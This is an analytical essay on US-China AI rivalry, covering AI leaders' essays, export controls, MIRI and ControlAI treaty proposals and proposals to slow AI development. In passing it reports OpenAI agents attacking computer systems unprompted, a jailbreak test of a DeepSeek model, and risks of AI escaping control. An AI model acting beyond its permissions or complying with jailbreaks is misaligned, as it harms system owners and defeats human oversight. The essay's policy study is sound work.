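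In June, Amodei developed the entente into a proposal for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Party could not join without giving up methods he thinks it already uses. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that an engineered pathogen or a runaway AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that a closed coalition would struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy.

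In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown and went further towards a deal. It proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the pace of AI agreed among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In January, Amodei had seen no way to convince those governments to stop. He came to want a slowdown because of news about AI, not China. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while holding firm on export controls.

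In this later version, beliefs about China determine how long a slowdown can last. According to Bauschard, the September essay says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Party. It also predicts that those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". This prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where Amodei treats the OpenAI incident as a warning to every company and says that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by describing AI as something that may escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China.

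### Andreessen, Wang and OpenAI: victory as an argument for policy

Other well-known arguments for an AI race are closer to campaign material. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation quoted by Transformer, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. He is claiming both that China seeks global dominance and that its success is a greater risk than any danger from AI itself.

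In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with military contracts. The advertisement was addressed to the new president and read "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter warning of China's rapidly growing AI capabilities and proposing a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both the letter and the testimony were about China's capabilities rather than its intentions.

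OpenAI's 2025 submission on the administration's AI Action Plan promised that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI used China to support every proposal, from building data centres faster to loosening copyright rules for AI training. The contrast between democratic and autocratic values gives a reason to want American AI to do well, but the case for looser copyright rules also needs evidence that they would affect who wins.

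In 2017, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's May 2026 article has more evidence about what China is doing than any of the other texts. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has deployed them in its economy and army faster than the democracies have.

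The article calls the Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. It cites tens of billions of dollars of state spending on AI and semiconductors, and Chinese strategists who see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually overtake the American military. It also reports that the army has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is decent evidence that the Party wants military power from AI, but it does not show that the Party is racing for superintelligence, and Anthropic does not quite claim that it is. The article even warns against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, while Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage.

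The article's evidence of theft and evasion is more direct. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese labs have also used thousands of fraudulent accounts for what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which they collect an American model's answers and use them to train their own models. The article also cites the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance for training models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, although American law did not then forbid this.

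The article reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic accepts that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about AI safety, but says this has not brought Chinese practice up to American standards.

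Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best if the United States has a large lead in AI. It treats the lead as a source of leverage but gives no example of a lead in AI producing cooperation. It also does not discuss whether China would keep an agreement, though readers who accept its account of smuggling will probably have doubts.

### How well the common portrait holds up

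Together, these writers describe a Party that acts with a single will, is certain to seek dominance, steals as a matter of strategy and cares little about safety. No one text makes all four claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Arguments for an AI race present the Party and China's labs as having a single will partly through their choice of words. An Anthropic article describes Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Party and counts their smuggling and distillation as part of "the CCP's AI efforts". Yet the same article reports that Chinese executives openly complain about the chip shortage, while officials and state media insist that export controls are futile. It also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that labs distil to avoid investing in their own data, which is an ordinary commercial reason. The best defence of the single-will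 view is that the Party doesn't need to direct a lab day to day if it can take over the lab's model when it matters. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software flaws and chain them together. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build such a model, the Party would have had first access to it, which is a reasonable expectation in a one-party state.

The best defence of the claim that China will certainly seek dominance does not depend on what China wants today. Intentions can change within months, whereas chip factories and secure data centres take years to build. As AI becomes visibly more powerful, any government will be more tempted to pursue it. A country that wrongly assumed its rival would stay out of the race might never recover, so preparing for a Chinese effort is prudent even if none exists yet. This argument supports taking precautions, but it does not show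 that China will seek dominance. It is a much better reason to guard American models and keep computing power in reserve than to start a provocative crash programme.

The claim that China steals American AI technology has the strongest factual support, and theft makes any American lead less secure than it looks. But this claim is in tension with the claim that China would keep advancing if the United States slowed down. Anthropic quotes an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as the "back door" on which the country's labs depend. If they do, an American slowdown would slow them too, once they had caught up with what was already available to copy. A government that wanted cheap, useful AI and had no interest in superintelligence would also have good reason to let its companies copy.

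The evidence cited for the Party's indifference to safety mostly concerns misuse. A model that helps with malicious requests is dangerous, especially if anyone can download it, but it is weak evidence about whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI. A company can also have weak safety practices because it lacks money or time, or because no rules require better ones. How Chinese companies' precautions compare with those of American labs still matters in a race, because a rival that skips precautions can move faster, whatever its reasons.

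### The charges of mirroring and commercial interest

Critics say this description of the Party reflects American beliefs more than the Party's own. According to Transformer, American policymakers and technology leaders have projected their hopes and fears about AGI onto China, while Beijing's main AI plan does not mention AGI. Graham Webster of Stanford University told the magazine that Americans tell a heroic story about AGI in which one lab brings in a new era, and that he sees no equivalent in most Chinese discussion.

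The race texts partly support this charge. Andreessen's sentence describes both sides as pursuing global dominance, and Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, has said of the United States that "we have to dominate". Chinese commentators have noticed this. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, said Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, argued that a company stops being an ordinary technology firm and becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its product as settling the future of civilisation. Anthropic believes something similar about Chinese labs.

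A belief that comes from projection can still be true. Two rivals may want the same thing, and American ambition gives China a reason to develop its own. The charge of projection is strongest against writers who infer China's aim from the logic of AGI alone, as Aschenbrenner partly does, and weak against claims based on photographs, court cases or test results.

The charge of commercial motives is easier to document. Transformer traces companies' use of the China argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. In 2024, Andreessen's investment firm funded a website that warned that a California bill requiring safety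 tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. By 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

Anthropic also has commercial interests. In Stan's report, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its American competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf welcomes the warning about commercial races but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

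Having a motive for making an argument does not make the argument wrong. Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would use those chips, wants the controls tightened. At least one of them is wrong about what would help America, but both stand to profit from their advice, so knowing their interests doesn't help decide which. Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research groups that helped shape American export controls, and Chinese state media have an obvious reason to call those controls a plot.

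Anthropic's commercial interest matters most for the claims about distillation, because American AI companies are best placed to see it in their own records and outsiders have to take much of that evidence on trust. It matters much less for the smuggling case, which prosecutors brought, and the test on DeepSeek, which a government centre ran. It has no bearing on whether the Party used AI surveillance in Xinjiang.

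### The texts compared

| Text | Beliefs about China | Evidence or argument offered | Policy drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Aim: will race once it grasps AGI. Consent: only after losing. Compliance: any state would be tempted to cheat | Chinese industrial capacity, espionage, the Party's record; admits not knowing its intentions | Build a lead of about two years, then offer a deal |
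| Amodei's "entente" (2024) | Consent: authoritarian states will respond to rewards and threats | A strategy credited to a RAND draft | Allies scale up AI and deny chips to rivals |
| Andreessen, Wang and OpenAI (to 2025) | Aim: China is a contender for dominance | China's rising capabilities (Wang); democratic against autocratic AI (OpenAI) | Less safety regulation (Andreessen); a plan to win the "AI war" (Wang); data centres and looser copyright rules (OpenAI) |
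| Amodei (January 2026) | Aim: would keep going if democracies stopped. Consent: no visible way to persuade it | AI's value, the lack of enforcement, surveillance of Uyghurs | Deny chips and spend the lead on safety |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Aim: wants AI leadership. Concern: growing among researchers, weak in practice. Consent: talks go best from a large US lead | State spending, military use, smuggling, distillation, safety tests | Tighten export controls, deter distillation, export American AI |
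| Amodei (September and November 2026) | Concern: Chinese projects will run alignment risks. Consent: coordination is worth attempting. Compliance: hard to verify | Mainly new evidence about the dangers of AI | Slow down within the American lead, seek coordination, keep export controls |

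## What proposals for AI agreements assume about China

People who want to restrain AI also make assumptions about China, though few rely on it being friendly. Their proposals range from a slowdown by the United States alone to a twenty-year treaty under which Beijing would have to police its own companies and local officials.

### Restraint without China's consent

mtslive, in *America First*, points out that people want a global deal largely because they fear that China would overtake an American industry that slowed down. The newsletter holds that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could set the pace by itself. If Chinese labs rely on distillation, a slower America would slow them too, but not for long. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The case for pacing alone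 depends on what Chinese labs can do without American models to copy, so better information about Beijing's motives would hardly affect it.

A second approach relies on the threat of sabotage instead of trust. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two months after Wang's "AI War" advertisement. They argue that if a state saw that a rival's AI project was about to give the rival dominance, it would disrupt the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, with attacks on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They oppose an American crash programme because China would notice and could disrupt it.

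This strategy requires Beijing to dread American dominance and to expect that a Chinese bid for dominance would be sabotaged. It can work even if Beijing does not fear rogue AI or keep its promises. Each side must also be able to see how close the other is to dominance, which is a weak point. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead. They add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Evidence that China could hide a project until it was finished, or that it would answer sabotage with war, would undermine the strategy, while evidence that its leaders were well-meaning would matter much less.

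### McGuire's case for pressure first

McGuire wants a signed agreement eventually, but he thinks Beijing will not negotiate one in good faith today. He sees three ways to change that. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. Washington could instead wait for a disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes in export controls to widen the American lead while holding a narrow dialogue about safety. He considers only the last responsible.

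McGuire's doubts come partly from arms control, which he worked on at the State Department. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire adds that China has never had a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He writes that nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union had achieved nothing before the crisis, and that within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

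He expects that if the gap were wide and growing, Chinese leaders would see American AI as a profound threat and want to negotiate even modest limits on it. They would then comply for fear of being caught, but he says an agreement reached today would be impossible to verify.

### Would a wider gap make China readier to sign?

Part of McGuire's prediction is plausible. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A government that felt this way would have good reason to want limits on American AI, but equally good reason to build a comparable model of its own.

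China's reasons for accepting limits on itself are less clear. A deal made when the US lead was largest might keep China in second place, which Salib thinks Beijing will refuse. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, the trailing state was slower than the leader to accept a pause. The United States might also see less reason to give anything up in return if it were two years ahead.

McGuire's Cold War example does not settle the matter. The agreements of 1963 followed a crisis that frightened both sides, so they fit his third option, waiting for a crisis, better than they fit pressure. The United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which is consistent with his view that a lead helps. But the two sides first signed a treaty limiting their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. In 1946, when only the United States had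 the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control and kept working on its own bomb.

Critics reply that pressure will confirm Beijing's suspicion that talk of safety is a way to hold China back. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) warn that China would see any pressure on its open-weight models as a backdoor attempt to make it less competitive. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeff Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if inspectors come to rely on verification devices built into the chips. He also doubts that a larger American lead makes anyone safer. He cites the *Racing to the Precipice* model, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams in a race, with little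 on how far ahead the leader is.

Chinese state media have reacted much as these critics would expect. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the company's May paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it advised tougher measures when it could have advocated dialogue. In early September, the state broadcaster set out two principles for AI talks, which many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The first was that genuine security threats must be distinguished from mere technological competition, and the second was that any American rules must bind American companies too. State media might denounce American pressure whether or not it changed the government's position, so the complaints are weak evidence that pressure backfires. But the first principle is a real problem for McGuire's plan, which uses technological competition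 to get a security agreement.

The record since export controls began in 2022 does not strongly support either side. The two governments held an AI dialogue in 2024 and agreed in May 2026 to hold another, so pressure has not stopped China from talking, but it has not produced a Chinese offer to limit AI development either. McGuire can answer that loopholes have kept the American lead too small for a fair test. He may be right, but then his central claim is untested. There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that a visible American lead gives China a reason to discuss American AI.

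McGuire's advice would change if Beijing were already willing to bargain seriously, because Washington would then be straining relations to get something it could have had anyway. It would also change if Beijing responded to a widening gap with a crash programme, since maximum pressure would then speed up the race it was supposed to end.

### Parallel steps and talks about pacing

MacCarthy and Schonander propose talks without bargaining. Technical experts from the American and Chinese governments would meet regularly to compare how they test AI models before release and how they reduce a short list of risks. The list might include cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and defective code that could bring down critical infrastructure. Each government would then decide for itself what to do. Export controls and China's access to American models would stay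 off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

They take the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as the example to follow. By their account, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and each had its own reasons for the policy. They also blame the failure of the Geneva talks that year on mismatched delegations, a problem much easier to fix than the bad faith McGuire sees.

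MacCarthy and Schonander can recommend all this without assuming that China keeps its promises, since it would not be making any. They do have to assume that Beijing worries about some of the same risks. Otherwise, Chinese officials would mostly use the meetings to learn how Americans test their models. The plan's weakness is that it does little to end a race. The assurance game calls for each side to hold back if the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out that kind of conditional restraint, and they would postpone red lines and limits on releases until the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

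Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) would put the speed of AI development on the agenda immediately. The report argues that self-interest is enough to motivate such talks. The Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The report suggests that the Party probably believes it has its own labs under control, and so worries more about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. This is only an inference from the Party's priorities, though a reasonable one. If Beijing were confident that it could contain any rogue AI, whoever built it, it would have much less reason to cooperate.

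The report suggested, among other things, that the September talks set up a hotline for urgent AI incidents and agree on a definition of a "genuine security threat", which takes up the state broadcaster's first principle. It also proposed that both countries publish their research on alignment and control. The United States could benefit from publishing its research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might use American methods to make their models safer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using the same dialogue to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

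### The 2026 calls for coordinated pacing

AI companies began to make similar proposals in the summer of 2026. In June, three weeks after urging Washington to extend its lead over China, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together. Quartz (2026) reports that co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, made the proposal because AI might soon be able to design its own successors. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's conditions required well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to agree to stop on the same terms. Slashdot quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

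Under these conditions, a single Chinese lab near the frontier could block the pause by refusing to let anyone check its work. Anthropic therefore needs China's consent and proof of compliance, though it does not need to trust anyone. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations called the idea "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". If McGuire is right about how Beijing sees arms control, consent will be hard to get. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai remarked on the proposal's strict limitations.

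On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. Dario Amodei signed it. The petition says every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for a slowdown now or mention China.

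The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its lab DeepMind, together about 4 percent of those companies' staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that Sam Altman had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought only the United States and China would be needed to begin with.

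The signatories are asking for an option, so they need very little confidence that China would cooperate. If the tools are cheap to build, even a small chance that Beijing would agree to use them could justify the work. The international part of the effort would be pointless only if Beijing were almost certain to refuse, and even then some of the tools might help the United States slow down alone.

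In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. His recommendation follows from his beliefs about AI, and his essay never mentions China, unlike OpenAI's submission to the government a year earlier. People who doubt, as the Internet Governance Project (2026) does, that AI will improve itself beyond human control have little reason to want a slowdown, whatever China intends.

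### Treaties that China would have to sign and enforce

Advocates of the "contain and verify" approach argue that if the United States built powerful AI first, China could still build it later, perhaps less safely. The United States would still need lasting assurance about what Chinese labs were doing, and China would want the same about American ones. Advocates therefore think that both those who want to win and those who want an agreement need reliable ways to check on a rival. The case for mutual containment would be much weaker if the United States could use force to permanently prevent China from building such AI, as some advocates of a race expect.

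MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 describes in detail what mutual containment might involve. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. During the halt, which could last for decades, the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers achieve more with less compute.

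MIRI assumes that the two governments will distrust each other. Its draft agreement relies on foreign inspectors with physical access to chips, and on each country's own intelligence services, because each government will assume that the other is hiding chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that if other methods fail, states could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against sites developing superintelligence. A signatory that violated the agreement would therefore face much the same threat as in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

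MIRI's draft agreement depends on both governments being frightened of AI. MIRI said that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt, but it expects that leaders who understood the danger would agree, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the fear of falling behind could outweigh such a risk. If Chinese leaders understood the danger and still preferred to take the risk, MIRI's plan would fail because China would not agree to it. A belief that China tends to cheat would be a smaller problem for the plan, provided that inspectors could find the chips.

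American reluctance could be as large an obstacle as Chinese reluctance. MIRI lists the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of its proposed agreement. Losing that lead would make the agreement harder for the United States to accept, but easier for China than one that kept it in second place.

ControlAI, a campaign group, asks more of China's government in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Its plan begins with a twenty-year ban on building superintelligence. Each country would ban AI systems that improve other AI or can escape their environment, and would license the most powerful models. National regulators, independent of political decision-makers, would enforce the rules and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies.

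This arrangement suits a country where regulators can defy the government, which China's cannot. They answer to the Party and enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow its priorities. If the leadership wanted a lab to succeed, an official who tried to close it would soon be removed. Local governments are also a problem, because the Party rewards their leaders for growth and investment. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution in 2013, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. They complied only after the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local officials would likely protect an AI lab in the same way if it brought their province jobs and prestige.

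The treaty proposed in *A Narrow Path* depends more on whether Beijing can make its own companies and provinces obey than on Beijing's intentions, so it could fail even if China's leaders sincerely wanted it to work. China's civil nuclear industry offers a more suitable model of oversight than a new independent regulator. Its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, but they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and have a good reputation for technical competence. International inspectors could check data centres in a similar way.

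China could also sign a treaty sincerely and abandon it later if its circumstances changed. While China depends on foreign chips, a deal that guarantees a supply gives it a reason to comply, but that reason will weaken as its own chips improve. Ding warns in ChinAI that American export controls may speed up that improvement. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chip industry will soon challenge the American lead. If Ding is right, though, the pressure that McGuire hopes will bring China to an agreement would also make it easier for China to leave one.

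## Assumptions about China in US executive strategy, 2023 to 2025

Presidents Biden and Trump both treated China as the main US rival in AI, but their officials disagreed about what the two countries were competing for. Biden's officials worried most about China's military having powerful AI, while Trump's leading AI advisers worried more that the rest of the world would come to depend on Chinese technology. In their public documents, both administrations wrote far more about China's aims than about whether China fears losing control of AI, would sign an agreement to limit it, or would keep to that agreement.

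### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned the principle of staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He described a competitor that was "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and would spend almost without limit to do it.

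Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave the reasons. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the department saw in China a "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the chips against American interests. Its examples were weapons design (including nuclear weapons), military planning, autonomous military systems and surveillance. It did not claim that China was pursuing superintelligence.

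The Commerce Department relied heavily on its beliefs about military-civil fusion, a policy through which Beijing tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Officials concluded that exporters could no longer easily tell which goods would end up in weapons, so they would presume against granting most licences for advanced chips. They based this presumption on their judgment of the Chinese state's intentions, and hardly considered those of the particular buyer.

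The department tightened the controls a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). This time it said China had a "goal of surpassing the military capability of the United States and its allies", citing the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. It also raised concerns that frontier models could help with cyberattacks, target recognition and uncrewed combat systems. Unlike the 2030 target, which appears in a published Chinese plan, the claim about military goals relies on intelligence that outsiders can't check.

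By then the department had public reports of Chinese companies evading the rules by buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. Officials also closed a technical gap that would have let a buyer combine many smaller chips to match a restricted one. They assumed that companies would exploit any gap in the rules, which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing would break a treaty.

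The administration targeted chips because of a belief about AI. The first controls came a month before ChatGPT. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* recalled that few people outside the labs then accepted that models would keep improving as developers added data and compute. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that the "real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan also linked the controls to AI in a discussion published by The Cipher Brief (2024).

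None of this required officials to expect superintelligence. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, gave a purely military reason for them in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, saying that AI was going to drive the future of military operations.

### Safety rules, talks and controls together

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, mostly concerned AI made in America. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it committed the government to promoting AI safety abroad, including with competitors. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes the order's premise that harnessing AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks". He thinks the Biden administration saw AI as a race that a country could lead but might never win. If so, it made sense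 to protect the American lead while working on dangers both countries faced.

In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says he took office believing that China was determined to surpass the United States as the world's leading power, and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however the competition turned out. The first belief led him to restrict technology, and the second led him to negotiate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), relations were in free fall and mutual trust had collapsed when Biden took office.

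The administration kept its talks about AI risk separate from its chip policy. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in 2023, Chinese officials asked her to relax its chip controls. She refused, telling reporters that "we don't negotiate on matters of national security" (Fortune, 2023). The two governments held their AI dialogue in 2024 and agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan calls that agreement "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and says it took a year to persuade Beijing. He still wanted more agreements to follow, so he evidently thought China would agree to something, if slowly.

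Sullivan also meant the controls to show restraint, so that China would be careful about retaliating. He called them a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. He says this worked, since China responded with manageable restrictions on materials such as gallium and germanium. But Chinese officials had also heard him call for the largest possible lead, which made the restraint harder to believe.

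Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, challenged Sullivan on the controls in mid-2025. Their defenders had first said the aim was to deny China military applications, then frontier models, and more recently to let America run ten times as many AI workers as China. Labenz wondered whether Chinese leaders might feel as Japan's did when the United States cut off their oil before Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that he had seen no sign that Beijing felt it must go to war, and that it largely believed its own claims that the controls were futile. His reply is a reasonable answer to the fear of war, but it does less to address the worry that the controls made American talk of safety look like a cover for containment.

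The National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024 dealt mainly with slow American adoption of AI. As Sullivan explained on The Cognitive Revolution, the White House told the security agencies that the United States led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in using the technology. The drafters also warned that competitors had made AI a top strategic priority and might soon spend more than American developers could match without government help. The Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum when Sullivan spoke.

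### The AI Diffusion rule and the belief that AGI was near

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to most of the world. The AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers: 18 close allies kept easy access to American chips, most other countries faced limits, and rivals such as China stayed shut out (GZERO Media, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security also began to control exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced closed models. Officials said they wanted to stop China from getting American technology through third countries and to keep AI from strengthening China's military (Axios *AI+*, 2025).

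Some observers thought the rule also reflected a belief that AGI was near. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that the rule was a "break in case of emergency" policy, and that officials had identified the emergency as AGI arriving within a few years. Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI* likewise called it a bet on AGI. Allen's reading is plausible, since limits on friendly countries make more sense if computing power over the next few years could decide the contest. But concern about smuggling through third countries could also explain much of the rule.

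Sullivan's account supports a milder version of Allen's reading. He told Labenz that he had treated transformative AI within a couple of years as a "distinct possibility" that policy had to take into account, but not as a certainty. Officials also had reason to doubt their view of China's intentions, because they had misjudged its capabilities. Shortly before the rule appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that outperformed every American open-source language model. TIME reported that this surprised officials who had believed China lagged behind.

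### Did fear of China drive every decision?

In January 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Biden's senior officials had said privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. It summarized their view as "nothing else matters, they basically said". Transformer cites this report in arguing that the administration had come to believe in a race to AGI whose winner would gain lasting dominance.

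The quotation can't support a claim that strong, because it is the reporters' paraphrase of unnamed people and describes what the Americans wanted, not what China was trying to do. It also fits poorly with other evidence. Officials spent a year negotiating a nuclear statement with Beijing and required American labs to report their safety tests, which they would hardly have done if they cared about nothing else. In the same article, Sullivan advised Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

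When Labenz asked Sullivan why Americans should worry about China, Sullivan named subsidised exports that could hollow out American industry, pressure on the NBA after a team manager supported protesters in Hong Kong, malware planted in American infrastructure, and a huge military build-up. He did not mention a Chinese project to build superintelligence. His argument for withholding chips depends on only two premises, that AI may bring great military power and that China hopes to surpass the United States, so it would hold even if nobody in Beijing was thinking about AGI.

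### Trump's race for markets

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said R1 proved the president right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks was suggesting that China would not hold its own companies back, but Werbach points out that China had been more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy without naming a rival.

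Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that he accused "some authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it for military power, surveillance and propaganda. Biden's Commerce Department had described China in similar terms. But Biden's officials also wanted safety rules for American companies, while Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

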